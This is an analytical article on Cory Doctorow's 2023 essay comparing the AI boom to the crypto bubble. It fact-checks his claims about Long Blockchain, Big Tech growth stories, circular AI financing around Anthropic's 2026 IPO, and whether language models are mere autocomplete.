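# Cory Doctorow's "The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble" (2023)

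## The March 2023 essay and the crypto crash behind it

Cory Doctorow posted the essay *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* on 9 March 2023 on Pluralistic, the blog he has run since 2020. Doctorow is a Canadian-British science fiction writer and journalist who has long campaigned against restrictive copyright and technology monopolies, much of that time with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In the essay, he argued that the companies and investors promoting artificial intelligence in early 2023 were repeating what cryptocurrency promoters had just done, and that some of them were the same people.

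A bubble is a period when prices and investment rise far above what the underlying business can earn, and then fall. "Crypto" covers cryptocurrencies and other products that run on blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers. One of those products is the non-fungible token, or NFT, a blockchain entry sold as proof of owning a digital item such as a picture.

The crypto market peaked at about $3 trillion in November 2021 and lost more than two-thirds of that value by the end of 2022. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, and FTX could not pay them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use their deposits. When Doctorow wrote the essay, Bankman-Fried was under house arrest at his parents' home in California, awaiting trial. A jury convicted him of fraud later that year. ChatGPT was three months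 old when the essay appeared, as OpenAI had released it less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It ran on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

### The iced tea company

Doctorow opens with Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a soft-drink maker that renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp. in December 2017 and said it would look for blockchain developers to invest in or work with. By Doctorow's figures, its shares rose by as much as 400%, although the company had announced no specific use of a blockchain. Fortune (2017) listed former makers of juice, sports bras and sofas among the firms that had recently made similar changes. Doctorow says Nasdaq delisted Long Blockchain after it settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over fraudulent statements to investors. He writes that "today" the shares trade over the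 counter, outside the main exchanges, and the company is worth $36 million, down from $138 million.

Doctorow is right about the price jump, which the SEC (2021) put at more than 380% at the day's peak. He is mostly wrong about the aftermath.

Nasdaq delisted the company on its own initiative, almost three years before any settlement. According to Nasdaq's *Delisting Determination* (2018), the exchange notified the company on 15 February 2018, rejected its appeal, halted trading on 12 April and removed the stock on 18 June. The accusation of misleading investors also came from Nasdaq, whose staff wrote of "public statements designed to mislead investors", as the Long Island newspaper Newsday reported at the time. The company said it strongly disagreed.

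Long Blockchain settled with the SEC in February 2021 over missing reports. According to FX News Group's *SEC revokes registration of Long Blockchain Corp securities* (2021), the company had filed no annual report since the one for 2017 and no quarterly report since September 2018. The SEC revoked the registration of its shares, which CoinDesk explained ended trading in them among US investors. Newsday gave their last over-the-counter close as $1.12. Doctorow's "today" was therefore about two years out of date. He may have relied on an old source, since a footnote in a later Spanish translation of the essay cites a March 2019 Cointelegraph article for the two market values.

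The $138 million figure is also doubtful. Shen (2018), in *Here's Why Long Blockchain Is Tanking Amid the Bitcoin Carnage of 2018*, put the peak at $95 million and the value just after Nasdaq halted trading at $7.4 million, a steeper collapse than the one in the essay.

Doctorow was right that no blockchain business ever appeared. In January 2018, the company announced a plan to spend up to $4.2 million on servers for mining, the computing work that earns new coins (Fortune, 2018), but it dropped the plan within weeks. The SEC wrote in its order that the business "never became operational".

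He also missed the insider trading case, which would have helped his argument more than any other part of the story. In July 2021 the SEC charged three men over trading in the company's shares. According to its complaint, Eric Watson, who secretly held a controlling role at the company, shared a draft of the announcement with his broker, Oliver Barret-Lindsay, who tipped off a friend, Gannon Giguiere. Giguiere bought 35,000 shares within hours and sold them within two hours of the announcement, for a profit of more than $160,000. He later accepted a penalty of $325,000 (SEC, 2024), and Barret-Lindsay accepted one of $75,000 (SEC, September 2024). Neither admitted or denied the allegations.

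This is close to a pump-and-dump, the fraud Doctorow sees everywhere in crypto, in which insiders talk up an asset they own and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. But the SEC charged these men with insider trading and did not charge the company with lying, and $160,000 is small compared with the figures in the essay.

### What Doctorow already thought of crypto

In May 2021 Doctorow still had hopes for web3, the proposal to rebuild internet services on blockchains and tokens, though he was already skeptical about cryptocurrencies. Cryptonewz (2021) reported a public conversation in which he imagined a web where any service could connect to any other, even if its owner objected, and called the prospect "an exciting watershed".

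By January 2022 he had turned against the underlying technology as well. In Pluralistic's *The Inevitability of Trusted Third Parties* (2022), he described meeting someone from a charity that wanted to record on a blockchain how farmers had grown each crop, so that nobody could sell ordinary produce as ethical. Doctorow asked how a shopper could know that the entry was true and that the potato in the store was the one in the entry. The answer was that auditors would certify both. But the project existed because shoppers could not trust the people who certify produce, and a permanent public record of their word does not make it more reliable. He wrote in mock algebra that if the problem with a blockchain added equals the problem without one, the blockchain is worth zero. The only use he could find was automatically settling bets on other people's mortgages, the kind of bets that had helped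 cause the 2008 financial crisis. A sympathetic critic in The Brick House's *Boom Times* (2022) agreed with him about trust but called his dismissal of crypto's uses "plain wrong".

His view of crypto prices came from Alex Pickard of the investment firm Research Affiliates, whose analysis he summarized in Pluralistic's *Podcasting "The Byzantine Premium"* (2022). Pickard splits the price of a coin into four parts:

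- its fair value, meaning its usefulness as money;
- a premium for having bought before others saw the point;
- a premium from buyers who expect the price to rise;
- a "Byzantine premium" from confused people who fear missing out and assume that everyone else knows something.

If a coin became ordinary money, the part of its price above fair value would disappear. The coin would become more useful, but Doctorow doubted that this could make up for the loss. Advocates were promising both a valuable asset and a working currency, when they could have only one.

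In May 2022, Doctorow described who gains from crypto in the Pluralistic post *Wework founder raises $70m for blockchain-based, "voluntary" carbon credits*. It argues that venture capital firms liked coins because they could sell them to the public early, without a regulator stopping them, and get out before the company behind the coin collapsed. Small investors could not judge the product, so they relied on the reputation of the firms that were selling.

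### From crypto to AI

The first part of the 2023 essay builds on these ideas. Doctorow writes that Long Blockchain was amateurish compared with the crypto operators of 2022, who had NFTs, a Super Bowl advertisement and hundreds of millions of dollars for election campaigns. He means above all Bankman-Fried, who publicly supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Doctorow argues that the only real money in crypto was working people's retirement savings, which insiders took in exchange for worthless coins. He called the episode blockchain's "final pump-and-dump", but he was wrong at least about "final", since bitcoin passed its 2021 peak in March 2024.

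He also claimed that the trillions of dollars in losses were "nowhere to be seen in the real economy", because the wealth had never existed. But the day before he posted, Silvergate, a California bank that held dollars for crypto exchanges and investors, announced that it would close. Its customers had withdrawn more than $8 billion in the last quarter of 2022, as FTX collapsed, and the bank had sold bonds at a heavy loss to pay them. Three days after he posted, regulators shut Signature Bank in New York, which had about a fifth of its deposits from crypto firms.

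Crypto's role in Signature's failure is less clear. Signature collapsed in a run that followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, which had more to do with rising interest rates than with crypto. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, named poor management as the root cause of Signature's failure. It also faulted the bank for failing to understand the risk of relying on crypto deposits. The FDIC expected the failure to cost its insurance fund, which banks pay for, about $2.5 billion.

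Doctorow's claim holds in a weaker form. The value of coins fell by about $2 trillion without causing a recession, which suggests that much of the "wealth" was only a price on a screen. But people had put real dollars into crypto, some of that money sat in ordinary banks, and the damage spread when its owners withdrew it. His next paragraph describes another loss in the real economy, the savings of working people.

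Doctorow turns to AI by observing that Bankman-Fried's backers, and the swindlers who had escaped arrest, needed something new to sell. His first example is Morgan Stanley, which had promoted crypto and now promoted AI. "Blockchain was a solution in search of a problem," he writes. "So is AI." Crypto's critics were already describing blockchain this way, as a group of technologists did in a letter to the US Congress in June 2022. The security researcher Bruce Schneier backed that letter in *On the Dangers of Cryptocurrencies and the Uselessness of Blockchain*, arguing that blockchains do nothing that their proponents say they do.

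The Pluralistic essay makes a narrower case about AI. Doctorow concedes some uses, namely automated personality quizzes at BuzzFeed and slightly better playlists at Spotify, but says that no number of them would add up to something like the internet of the 1990s, to which Bank of America's analysts had compared AI. He adds that the early internet was cheap to enter and frightened large companies, whereas large companies were promoting AI. That point concerns who benefits, but a technology can enrich incumbents and still be very useful.

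Next he says that AI has "all the hallmarks of a classic pump-and-dump, starting with terminology", since the products are neither artificial nor intelligent and "machine learning" does not learn. He calls ChatGPT a sophisticated autocomplete. He likes an Italian politician's proposal to say SALAMI instead of AI, because few people would ask whether a SALAMI deserves human rights. Misleading names may well help a seller, but a pump-and-dump requires a sale, and the essay names nobody who was unloading AI shares on the public.

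The passage on fear is more careful than its tone suggests. Doctorow says it is "possible" that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of dangerous AI to boast about how powerful their product is, and he faults critics who repeat such claims without checking them. He then considers what else might explain the fear if it is sincere. He borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "Slow AIs", which do harm even when the people nominally in charge try to stop them. He suggests that an executive who fears a machine beyond his control may be describing his own company. The writer Ted Chiang had argued in 2017 that the superintelligence Silicon Valley imagines is unchecked capitalism in disguise. Doctorow's guess about motives has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

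### Wages and voices

The essay ends with creative workers, for whom Doctorow has a concrete proposal. He thinks the main issue for artists is whether employers will use image generators to pay them less, and he is sure that they will. He says textile mill owners bought automatic looms to replace skilled workers with cheap child labor. He considers copyright less important because image generators, "except in some edge cases", neither store nor reproduce the pictures they analyze.

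This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that AI has no problem to solve. For an employer, the wage bill is a problem, and if AI can cut it, AI has paying customers. The two claims are consistent only if employers buy systems that do the work badly, which Doctorow does not say outright.

Doctorow's example is voice acting. Citing a report in Vice, he says actors recording for game companies had to begin each session by granting "irrevocable permission to train an AI with my voice". Since no copyright in a voice existed, he reasons that the companies were betting that artists would campaign for one, legislators would create it, and employers would already own it.

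Doctorow was correct about copyright but too quick to say that the right did not exist at all. In 1988 a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler go to trial over a car advertisement that imitated her voice. In 2024 Tennessee extended property rights to a person's voice, which is the sort of right Doctorow expected companies to collect. But that same year California made certain contracts for a digital copy of a performer unenforceable if they are vague about how the employer will use the copy and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union.

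Doctorow offers two alternatives to a new individual right. One is to support the US Copyright Office in refusing copyright to machine-made works, so that companies that want to own what they publish have to hire people. The other is a collective right that no artist can sign away. His model is the rule that lets any musician record a song someone else has released, which he credits for Taylor Swift's new versions of her early albums. The example is weaker than he makes it, because Swift had signed away that freedom for some years in her old recording contract and had to wait for the clause to lapse.

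### Reception and omissions

The law and technology blog beSpacific excerpted the essay. In May 2024, the magazine of Mexico's national university published a lightly edited translation, *La IA es la nueva burbuja de las criptomonedas*, which repeats the mistake about the delisting. Doctorow has kept returning to the subject. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) introduced his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* with his complaint that he wrote it because he was sick of talking about AI.

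In the March 2023 essay, Doctorow leaves out two subjects that he later made central. He does not mention the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that companies promoted from 2021 as the successor to the internet, although it was the most obvious other candidate for a comparison with crypto. He also does not ask what would be left if the AI bubble burst. He took up that question in December 2023 in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023), where he began to sort technology bubbles by whether they leave anything behind.

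## Who promotes each bubble, and why

In 2023, Doctorow blamed the run of bubbles on particular people who had made money from crypto and needed something else to sell. By 2025, he was blaming investors' pressure on big technology companies to keep growing after they run out of new customers. Both explanations could be true, but the culprits differ, since the biggest technology companies had little to do with crypto.

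### The same people

Doctorow names none of Bankman-Fried's backers, and the only firm he shows promoting both crypto and AI is Morgan Stanley, which by 2023 was calling AI a $6 trillion opportunity. His evidence that the bank had hyped crypto is a news story about it starting a crypto research team. This is weak evidence, because a bank may research something simply because its clients ask about it. He could have cited the bank's decision in March 2021 to offer wealthy clients funds that held bitcoin, which no other large US bank had done, though it limited how much of their wealth clients could invest.

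Morgan Stanley's forecasts for AI kept growing. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), a lecture he gave in Seattle, Doctorow attributes a "$13T growth story" to the bank. The number probably comes from an August 2025 estimate that AI could add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the market value of the S&P 500. Most of that gain would go to companies that use AI, whereas Doctorow presents it as what AI sellers promise investors. The fees the bank earns from selling AI shares are a better reason to distrust its forecasts than its record on crypto. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named Morgan Stanley second, after Goldman Sachs, among the banks handling its flotation.

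Doctorow also lists the heads of Microsoft, YouTube, Spotify, Snap, BuzzFeed, Sports Illustrated and the talent companies Endeavor and CAA, but he shows them promoting only AI. He could have strengthened his case by mentioning that two of these companies had also shown interest in NFTs. YouTube's chief executive told video makers in January 2022 that the company was looking at NFTs, and Spotify let a few musicians display them on their pages that May. These were small experiments, though, that nobody's savings depended on.

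The overlap between crypto and AI promoters is larger than Doctorow showed. Bankman-Fried's companies had put about $500 million into Anthropic by the spring of 2022, and the managers of the FTX bankruptcy sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Sam Altman co-founded Worldcoin, a project that gives people crypto tokens in exchange for eye scans, and the company behind it raised $115 million two months after the essay appeared. Doctorow calls Altman a grifter but doesn't mention Worldcoin. The investment firm Sequoia Capital lost about $214 million on FTX and also owned part of OpenAI. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, raised $4.5 billion for crypto in May 2022 and led an investment in the French AI company Mistral at the end of 2023.

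CoreWeave is a more literal case of moving from crypto to AI. Three commodities traders started it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, to mine the cryptocurrency ether with graphics chips. The same kind of chip trains AI models, so they began renting out computing power. In March 2025 they took the company public, raising $1.5 billion. But they brought equipment from crypto and the skill to run it, and AI developers actually wanted both.

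The timing also weakens Doctorow's version. Bankman-Fried bought into Anthropic while crypto was still booming and before ChatGPT existed, so he was not looking for a replacement. Most of the money for AI also came from outside crypto. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. The two companies made their money from software, online shopping and cloud computing. Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, did profit from crypto, and in 2022 it paid the SEC $5.5 million to settle charges that it had not told investors how much crypto miners contributed to its sales. Crypto investors moved into AI, but the AI boom would have had plenty of money without them.

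### Why a dominant company needs a story

*Two weak spots in Big Tech economics* (March 2025) gives Doctorow's later explanation, which does not require the same people to promote each bubble. It starts from the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. Investors accept a high ratio for a growth stock, a share in a company they expect to become much larger, because they are paying for profits the company has not made yet.

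A company that dominates its market cannot keep growing in the same way. Google handles about 90% of web searches, so it cannot double its number of users. But its share price depends on investors expecting growth, and the company relies on that price because it can pay staff and buy other businesses partly with its own shares. Doctorow compares Amazon with Target, a US retail chain. If both want to hire the same engineer, Target has to offer dollars it earned or borrowed, while Amazon can offer shares it creates "by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet".

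If investors decide that Amazon has stopped growing, its share price falls, employees who took shares as pay become poorer and leave, and Amazon has to pay cash to hire replacements when it most needs good staff. Executives therefore need a believable account of where the next growth will come from. Doctorow's examples are a turn to online video, then crypto, NFTs, the metaverse and AI. He thinks executives want to win these bets, but that winning is "the secondary goal", after keeping investors convinced until the next bubble arrives.

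In March 2025, Doctorow gave Amazon's price-to-earnings ratio as 37.65 and Target's as 13.34, so an Amazon share cost $37.65 for each dollar of yearly profit per share. If Amazon's profit stayed the same and investors began to value it like Target, its share price would fall by about 65%. Doctorow says this would happen "on that day", but it need not. If Amazon's profits first grew 2.8-fold, which would take less than six years at 20% a year, its ratio could drop to Target's without any fall in the share price.

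Doctorow also understates what it costs a company to pay in shares. When Amazon gives an engineer a million dollars' worth of new shares, its existing owners hold a smaller part of the company, and if the price is fair, they lose a million dollars. Paying in shares costs them less than paying in cash only when the shares are overpriced. Doctorow's mechanism therefore works best for a company already in a bubble, so it better explains why bubbles last than how they start.

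Investors react to slow growth as sharply as Doctorow says. In February 2022, Meta lost almost a quarter of a trillion dollars in market value in a day after reporting disappointing growth. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, describes Google losing half a trillion dollars in a day in October 2026, after its search advertising grew more slowly than expected. But he links the slowdown partly to Google's AI search features, which earn little and draw people away from ordinary search ads.

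Dominant companies can also grow more than Doctorow suggests. Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its yearly revenue from $283 billion in 2022 to more than $400 billion in 2025, long after almost everyone had started using Google's search engine.

Crypto fits this account least well, because exchanges, coin issuers and venture capital firms did most of the selling, and they had no mature business to protect. Facebook did announce a digital currency called Libra in 2019, but regulators objected, and in January 2022 the project sold its assets to Silvergate, the crypto bank that collapsed in March 2023.

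### The metaverse as a test

Doctorow gets the facts wrong about the metaverse, which should be the best example because one dominant company renamed itself after it. In the March 2025 post, he cites critics for the claim that Facebook had put $1.2 billion into a virtual world with just 32 users. The article he links to is about Decentraland, a blockchain-based virtual world unconnected to Facebook. The $1.2 billion was roughly Decentraland's market value in October 2022, not anyone's spending. The reported user count was 38, which included only people who made a blockchain transaction in a single day. Decentraland said it had about 8,000 daily visitors.

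Doctorow's argument would have been stronger with the true figures for Meta. Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual worlds, headsets and smart glasses, lost about $77 billion from 2021 through 2025. Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, according to company documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and closed several of its virtual reality game studios. It was already moving money to AI glasses and shifting Horizon Worlds' focus to phones.

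But if Meta's main aim was to keep investors convinced, the project failed almost immediately. Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022. That October, the investor Brad Gerstner publicly asked the company to cap its metaverse spending at $5 billion a year. The shares nearly tripled in 2023, after Mark Zuckerberg cut more than 20,000 jobs and promised a "year of efficiency", but Reality Labs still lost more each year. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could ignore the other shareholders, so the simplest explanation is that he believed in the metaverse. This weakens Doctorow's best example, though it does not refute his theory for other companies.

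### Sharing out the wages

AI offers a dominant company much more room to grow than adding users would. In the Seattle lecture, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of the salaries and pay the other half to the AI seller. He imagines a salesman telling a hospital group to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists. The hospitals would save $20 million a year and pay $10 million of it for the AI. Doctorow expects the AI to do the work badly but thinks the hospitals will buy it anyway.

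AI differs most from crypto in the buyers it needs. The price of a coin depended on finding more people to buy coins, while an AI company, in Doctorow's account, needs employers to keep paying for its product. If the product is as bad as he says, some employers should notice and stop paying.

Some of the AI industry's sales, however, come from its own investors. *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (September 2025) describes Microsoft "investing" $10 billion in OpenAI by letting it use Microsoft's servers. OpenAI reports the $10 billion as an investment and spends it in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft then reports it as revenue. Nvidia also invests in data center companies that use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. In *Bubbles are REALLY evil* (May 2026), Doctorow calls such deals "obviously fraudulent" and accuses seven companies of passing around "the same $100b IOU".

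The $100 billion appears to be the amount that Nvidia said in September 2025 it might invest in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in early 2026 instead.

Lending customers the money to buy your goods is an old practice and usually legal, though it becomes fraud if a company lies to investors about it. It can make sales look stronger than they are, and those sales can disappear when the lending stops, as happened to the telephone equipment maker Lucent after the dot-com boom.

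Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was a large-scale example of such an arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic had committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The suppliers' money would cover more than a third of that year's bill. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that Amazon, another supplier, held notes that convert into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. This is circular in the way Doctorow describes, but Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus, whereas WorldCom, the telephone company he compares the AI industry with, hid billions of dollars of costs from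 its investors.

### Product, price and fraud

In a May 2026 summary of his book, *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow places AI in a "lineage of pump-and-dump swindles". The phrase combines three accusations for which the evidence is very different: that AI companies have no product people want, that investors pay too much for them, and that insiders are cheating the public.

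Doctorow was wrong about the product. In March 2025 he wrote that "hardly anyone uses AI". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It reached $33.2 billion after nine months, so third-quarter revenue exceeded that of the whole first half. PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, counted more than 1,000 customers paying Anthropic over $1 million a year. Crypto never had customers like these, though some of them may be overspending, and Landymore describes companies setting limits or switching part of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

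Doctorow was also too sure about profits. In September 2025 he wrote that AI companies "can't be profitable" and that every new customer increased their losses. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from notes that convert into shares, because the company had to record a loss on them as its expected share price rose. Its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, although revenue had grown more than 13-fold. Nolan also reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Anthropic says it made a profit of $1.6 billion, leaving out non-cash donations and the shares it gives its staff. Doctorow has a point here, since those shares are a real cost to the owners.

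OpenAI looks much more like the company Doctorow describes. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By the end of November, its sales had barely grown for two months, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Whether investors are paying too much is harder to settle. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. In September they were $518 billion, most of which the company could not cancel, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). These figures make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing very fast. Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, said in November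 that AI was "already a bubble". The European Central Bank noted similarities with the dot-com and subprime bubbles that month but did not conclude that AI was a bubble.

The share price has not settled the matter either, as buyers plainly disagree about what the company is worth. Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97. In *Heads they win. Tails you lose*, Blakeley (2026) put them near $85 two days later. Fortune reported that they briefly fell below the offer price but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

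The charge of fraud has the least support. A pump-and-dump needs insiders who sell, and Anthropic's existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, about 2.4%. They received roughly $2 billion, while the company received about $79 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reportedly going to sell about $250 million worth, according to Blakeley's *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (2026). That is a lot of money, but little compared with what insiders kept. Insiders could still sell later, since companies usually make them wait some months after a flotation. Blakeley's own complaint, which can be true without anyone lying, is that founders and bankers get paid whatever happens while the public carries the risk.

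### The young companies

A theory about companies that have run out of growth does not obviously explain OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021, because neither had a saturated market to distract investors from. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and Anthropic's at $965 billion in June. Investors were paying for growth that was already happening, whether or not it would last.

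In *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026), Doctorow offers a partial answer, arguing that some investors do not believe in AI at all but expect other people to. He borrows the economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing whom the other judges will choose. Such investors only need enough employers to buy AI for the price to rise, and to sell in time. This could explain investment in a company of any age, but it is nearly impossible to check because investors buy the same shares whether or not they believe in AI.

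Doctorow's earlier theory supports a better reply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft needed a growth story, and they could buy one by investing in young AI companies, which did not need one themselves. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Such increases count toward Amazon's reported profit, so a higher price for Anthropic makes Amazon look as if it is growing too. This explains why so much money was available to young AI companies before they had many customers, but not why more than a thousand businesses now pay Anthropic over a million dollars a year.

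## How AI was sold, and whether the sales talk was false

Businesses that pay Anthropic more than a million dollars a year could still have fallen for a sales pitch. Doctorow thinks employers fall for this one easily because they are told they can have a company without workers who argue. Since 2023 he has objected to the name "AI", to the idea that it thinks, to the warnings that it may be dangerous, and to the reminder that people once doubted the web too.

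### The name

Investors have paid extra for fashionable names before. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around when each name change was announced, the companies' shares gained on average about 74% more than market movements would explain. Companies that did hardly any business online gained about as much as the rest.

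Blockchain had a similar but shorter effect. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues studied US companies' first mentions of blockchain in certain filings to investors. If a company had only vague plans, its shares tended to jump and then lose most of the gain within about a month. Long Blockchain was an extreme case.

In April 2026 Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers that was selling off its shoe business, did with AI what Long Blockchain had done with crypto. It announced that it would rent out computing power for AI and call itself NewBird AI, and its shares rose more than fivefold in a day. Prosecutors have also accused some founders of lying about whether they used AI. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app called Nate by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. According to the prosecutors,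 workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

Doctorow is right that the label "AI" can attract investors' money by itself. But that doesn't show that the technology is useless. In 1999 investors overpaid for companies with ".com" in their names, and the internet turned out to be extremely useful.

The name is also much older than the boom. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a grant application, so it was a sales term of a kind from the start, though he had no shares to sell. Doctorow gave a better account of the name in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), an interview from October. He said people have called something different "AI" every five to ten years since the mid-1950s. In his account, they use the label for whatever they think only a conscious mind can do, and drop it when a machine does it without being conscious.

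### Autocomplete and parrots

Doctorow's main argument about the technology is that ChatGPT is a sophisticated autocomplete. In the 2023 Pluralistic essay, he illustrates this with a phone's autocomplete. If you usually type "hon" after "hey", the phone will suggest "hon" even when you are telling a stranger to stop texting you. If you type something you have never typed before, it suggests what most people would type next. Doctorow concludes that such programs are "profoundly conservative" because they predict that the future will be like the past.

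He took the academic version of this argument from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how often such words have occurred together, without reference to meaning, which readers then supply. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices they pick up from more web text than anyone could check. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

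A few days after releasing ChatGPT, Sam Altman replied in a tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Doctorow thinks Altman wants to reduce people to parrots so that his chatbots can count as their equals. The tweet is a joke, but it contains the argument that if people also think by predicting, showing that a machine predicts does not show that it can't think.

Doctorow didn't properly answer whether the sales talk was false until August 2026, in Pluralistic's *Dualism*. After 23 years together, he and his wife can often finish each other's sentences, and so can their phones. But when his wife says something he didn't expect, he can usually work out why, because he knows her. The phone can't, because it has only a record of which words followed which. Extrapolation can give the same answers as understanding for a long time, and the difference shows when a prediction fails.

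The essay's other model of ChatGPT is Ted Chiang's February 2023 comparison to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang's example was a Xerox photocopier that changed the room sizes on a floor plan. To save memory, the machine stored one copy of patches that looked alike, so it printed the wrong numbers in sharp type. He thought ChatGPT's false statements were errors of this kind, which a reader can find only by checking the original.

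Doctorow cited two cases in which ChatGPT failed. It told the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff that he was dead, and made up a believable link to an obituary in The Guardian. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, asked it to help him review a colleague's paper and reported that it "didn't help me do peer review at all". Both failures were real, and typical of early 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, five days after the essay appeared.

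### What a text predictor can learn

Chiang's essay contains the best objection to the autocomplete argument. He pointed out that you can compress a text most by understanding it. A program could store a million sums one by one, but learning to add would take far less space. Chiang thought the models of the time had not done this, since GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong.

"Predict the next word" describes what developers train a model to do, but it doesn't specify what the model has to learn to do it well. Suppose a model has to continue "48,317 + 26,594 =" and has never seen that sum. Being able to add will help it much more than counting which words usually follow which.

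Kenneth Li and colleagues found a simple example in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found a record of which pieces stood where inside the network, and when they altered this record, the network's next moves changed to fit the altered board. In the Jacobin interview, Doctorow says that chatbots sometimes put a chess piece on an occupied square because they "don't know what a chess board is". Chatbots do make such mistakes, but his explanation is too general, because a network can learn a board from the moves alone.

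Developers have also stopped relying on imitation. They now reward models for solving math problems correctly and writing programs that pass tests, which can teach a model methods that were rare or absent in the text it was first trained on.

If Doctorow's test is how AI performs when the past gives no guide, open problems in mathematics are a good place to apply it, because nobody has written down the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, was proved with AI in November 2026. That month OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes between the corners of many-dimensional solids. Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026) how Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted the disproof. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath,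 a set of research-level problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A peer reviewer needs to avoid these faults, so Salganik's complaint might still be justified.

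In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi holds that these systems are not minds but still expects a great deal from them. He and three colleagues had argued in the journal Science that large models are a "cultural technology", like writing or print, which lets people use what other people have learned. Print changed the world without thinking, so "it isn't intelligent" is a poor reply to someone who wants to sell a chatbot, though it may be a good reply to someone who wants rights for one.

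### Danger as advertising

In 2023, Doctorow suggested that executives' fear of AI was either a boast or dread of their own corporations, and he leaned toward the boast. Critics who repeat the boast engage in what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what a technology can do and adds only that the results will be terrible.

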